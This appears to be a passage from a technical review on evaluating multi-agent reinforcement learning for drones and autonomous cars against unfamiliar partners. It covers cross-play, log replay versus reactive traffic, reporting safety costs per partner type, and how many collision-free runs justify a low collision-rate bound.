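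In 64,000 simulated four-drone races with mixed opponents, policies trained through league play had the highest completion rate. Their average lap took 4.96 seconds, only 0.03 seconds longer than for policies trained alone. However, the test opponents came from the same kinds of training as the league's opponents, so the races tested new combinations of opponents more than new types.

In the real-world trials, a five-time Swiss champion flew five races against one drone and four against three drones. The pilot and a drone touched in mid-air once. One contact in nine races is compatible with a true rate of up to about 43% (the 95% upper bound), so the trials are too few to show how often such contacts would happen. The method also has no cost budget, but it does subtract penalties for crashing and for flying too close from the reward. A larger proximity penalty makes the drones safer but slower.

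### Drivers of other types

Partners from cross-play still share a training method. Held-out partners can differ much more, for example by driving aggressively or inattentively, or by following fixed rules. Many driving tests use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead.

In *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Yan and Liu (2026) trained a merging car together with eight cars on the main road and compared it with a car that had learned alone among IDM traffic. The table gives collisions per 500 test scenarios, averaged over five seeds.

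| Other cars in the test | Trained with other learners | Trained alone |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained policies | 0 | 0 |
| IDM | 0 | 0 |
| Constant speed, like a distracted driver | 15.4 | 15.6 |

The table shows collisions for both cars only in the last row. Joint training made almost no difference with drivers who never react. In that traffic, the jointly trained car averaged 1.8 metres per second, compared with 11.0 among the policies it had trained with, so the unfamiliar drivers affected its progress as well as its safety.

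*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested planners in 1,000 busy scenes with eight kinds of traffic. A self-play policy caused almost no collisions among cars driven by the same kind of policy. Its at-fault collision rate was about ten times as high among cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), and training for up to 100 billion agent steps did not eliminate the difference.

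They conclude that self-play policies overfit to their training partners. The collision rates are stronger evidence for this than the overall scores. A planner scores zero in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal, and otherwise scores up to 100 for driving quality.

| Planner | Score in self-play traffic | Score in IDM traffic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 45.1 | −24% |
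| IDM | 20.6 | 15.1 | −27% |
| PDM, a rule-based planner | 29.2 | 24.1 | −18% |
| SMART, which imitates human driving | 33.8 | 28.1 | −17% |

The other three planners had not trained by self-play, but their scores fell by similar proportions. Part of the self-play policy's drop is therefore probably due to the new traffic being harder for all the planners. A partner swap needs controls like these, which trained with neither type of traffic.

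Cautious cars can be harder partners than aggressive ones. The self-play policy scored 46.5 among aggressive cars but 40.1 among cautious ones. Distelzweig and colleagues observe that cautious cars can block the road, which is a particular problem for planners that don't negotiate.

### Recorded traffic that cannot react

Recorded traffic contains human habits and mistakes that a designer might not think to simulate. In log replay, the tested car replaces one recorded vehicle while the others follow their original paths. If the tested car slows down a second earlier than the original driver did, the vehicle behind may hit it.

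*AETHER* (2026) measures how collision counts change when other vehicles can react to the tested car. When the other vehicles only replayed recorded driving, 39–47% of episodes ended in a collision, mostly because a recorded vehicle hit the tested car. Nearly all of those were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed hard braking by the tested car. When the other vehicles could react, collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 to 9 in 656 matched episodes. Collisions that were the planner's fault went from 113 to 139, a difference that could be due to chance.

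Replay can also make a planner look safer than it is. If the recorded driver braked to let someone merge, the replayed car will brake again no matter how abruptly the tested car pulls out.

Reactive traffic avoids both problems, but it requires a model of human drivers, which may be wrong. *CaRL* (2025) tests a car that follows the path a human originally drove. The car scored 93.5 with replayed traffic but 80.3 with IDM traffic. Its path was the same in both tests, so the lower score probably reflects neighbours that moved differently from the real ones. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces IDM with learned models that react to the tested car. These models may be more realistic, but they still need checking against human responses to manoeuvres that the recordings don't contain.

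Testers can use both methods if they report the results separately. *CoPark* (2026) does this for a parking policy that learned by self-play. The policy collided in 6.0% of replay tests, 4.1% of tests with IDM cars and 3.6% of tests with copies of itself. The last two figures are too close to tell apart, given the variation between seeds. But the policy parked successfully in 84.7% of tests with IDM cars and only 80.4% of tests with copies, which competed with it for space. Replay is useful here as a harsh test of what happens when the other cars don't react.

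### Changing the density and the agent model

The next step is to change the number of agents while keeping their behaviour the same. When Geles and colleagues raced eight drones instead of the four used in training, the league policy's average race completion fell from about 90% to 56%.

A test that changes both the density of traffic and its behaviour is hard to interpret. In *AETHER*, replacing the usual traffic with a few IDM vehicles changed the outcome of about half the episodes and raised the scores, but the test could not separate the effect of having fewer cars from the effect of their different behaviour.

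Finally, the tester can keep the traffic fixed and give the car a wrong model of it. For example, the tester could raise every predicted probability of yielding by ten percentage points, or supply predictions meant for a different driver. The increase in cost measures how much the car's safety depends on accurate predictions. If neither cost nor reward changes, the policy is probably ignoring the model.

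Some policies have no separate model to alter, so the tester can only change the partner. In the merging example, the collision rate p(1 − q) rises by p percentage points for each percentage point that q falls. A car that always goes is therefore 20 times as sensitive to a change in q as one that goes 5% of the time.

A test of a leader–follower method needs a follower that does not respond as the leader expects. Zheng and Gu report no collisions for CSQ after convergence in the merging task, but the follower had trained with the leader. Replacing it with a driver who ignores the leader would show how much of that safety came from the follower.

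### What to report

Evaluations should report reward and cost separately, because a car that never moves can avoid every safety violation while making no progress. Even separate averages can mislead, as in the one-obstacle transport task from *SafeDiSTL*.

| Method | Reached the goal | No violations | Both in the same episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
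| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

MAPPO-Lagrangian reached the goal in a third of episodes and avoided violations in a third, but these were mostly different episodes. Only the last column shows how often the robots reached the goal without a violation.

An average over partner types can also hide poor results with one of them. Across Yan and Liu's three types of traffic, the jointly trained car collided in about 1% of scenarios, but with unresponsive drivers it collided in 3.1%. A report should therefore give the result for each partner type, along with the cost of the worst episodes, such as the average over the worst 10%.

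Evaluations should report violations during training separately if any of the learning will happen on real machines. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) reports the share of collision-free episodes separately for training and deployment, and it varies driving style and traffic density.

The spread across seeds matters because a company may deploy the result of a single training run. With two obstacles, *SafeDiSTL* averaged a safe-success rate of 16.2% over six seeds, with a standard deviation of 11.0 percentage points. A run one standard deviation below the average would succeed safely about 5% of the time, and a run one standard deviation above it about 27%.

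### How many collision-free runs are enough

A test with no collisions doesn't show that the collision rate is zero. If each episode has an independent probability p of a collision, the chance of seeing none in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A hundred episodes without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate as high as about 3%. Lowering that bound to 0.03% takes about 10,000 episodes without a collision. A single collision in those 10,000 would raise the bound to about 0.05%.

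Yan and Liu's jointly trained car had no collisions in 100 scenarios based on recorded highway traffic, but with so few scenarios, its true collision rate could still be as high as 3%. The recorded human drivers had no collisions either, although humans do crash while merging.

Comparing two methods can take more episodes than checking one. Suppose one car collides in 2% of encounters and another in 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 2,300 episodes with each car.

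The formula also assumes that the episodes are independent and resemble the conditions in which the car will operate. Ten thousand episodes with one IDM setting provide strong evidence about that setting and almost none about distracted drivers. If a car is safe with 20 randomly chosen drivers, it could still be unsafe with up to about 15% of all drivers, however many episodes it runs with each one. Partners that a designer picks by hand are not a random sample, so the designer has to weight the results for each type by how common that type is on the road.

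### The missing test for safe MARL

Most of the partner swaps above involve systems that treat safety as part of the reward. There is much less such evidence for methods that train several agents under explicit safety constraints. The experiments discussed so far cover 12 of these methods: MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian, Li and Azizan's algorithm, *SafeDiSTL*, LiRA, CG-CMARL, CA-MAMBA, Co2PO, CSQ, CS-MADDPG, HMARL-CBF and IP3O. No trained agent in those experiments faced partners from a separate training run or of a type held out of training.

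*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) points out that leading algorithms for working with unfamiliar teammates consider only reward and have no explicit constraints. It proposes using records of past interactions to choose a policy that satisfies such constraints with a stated level of confidence. The method represents teammates as types, so that confidence could be misplaced for a teammate that fits none of them.

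A first cross-play test would need no new training, because Gu and colleagues trained each algorithm five times on Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where several agents control one robot. On a two-agent task, combining the first agent from one run with the second from another gives 20 mixed pairs for each algorithm. Costs stayed close to zero under both algorithms when agents acted with their original partners, so any large increase would be easy to see.
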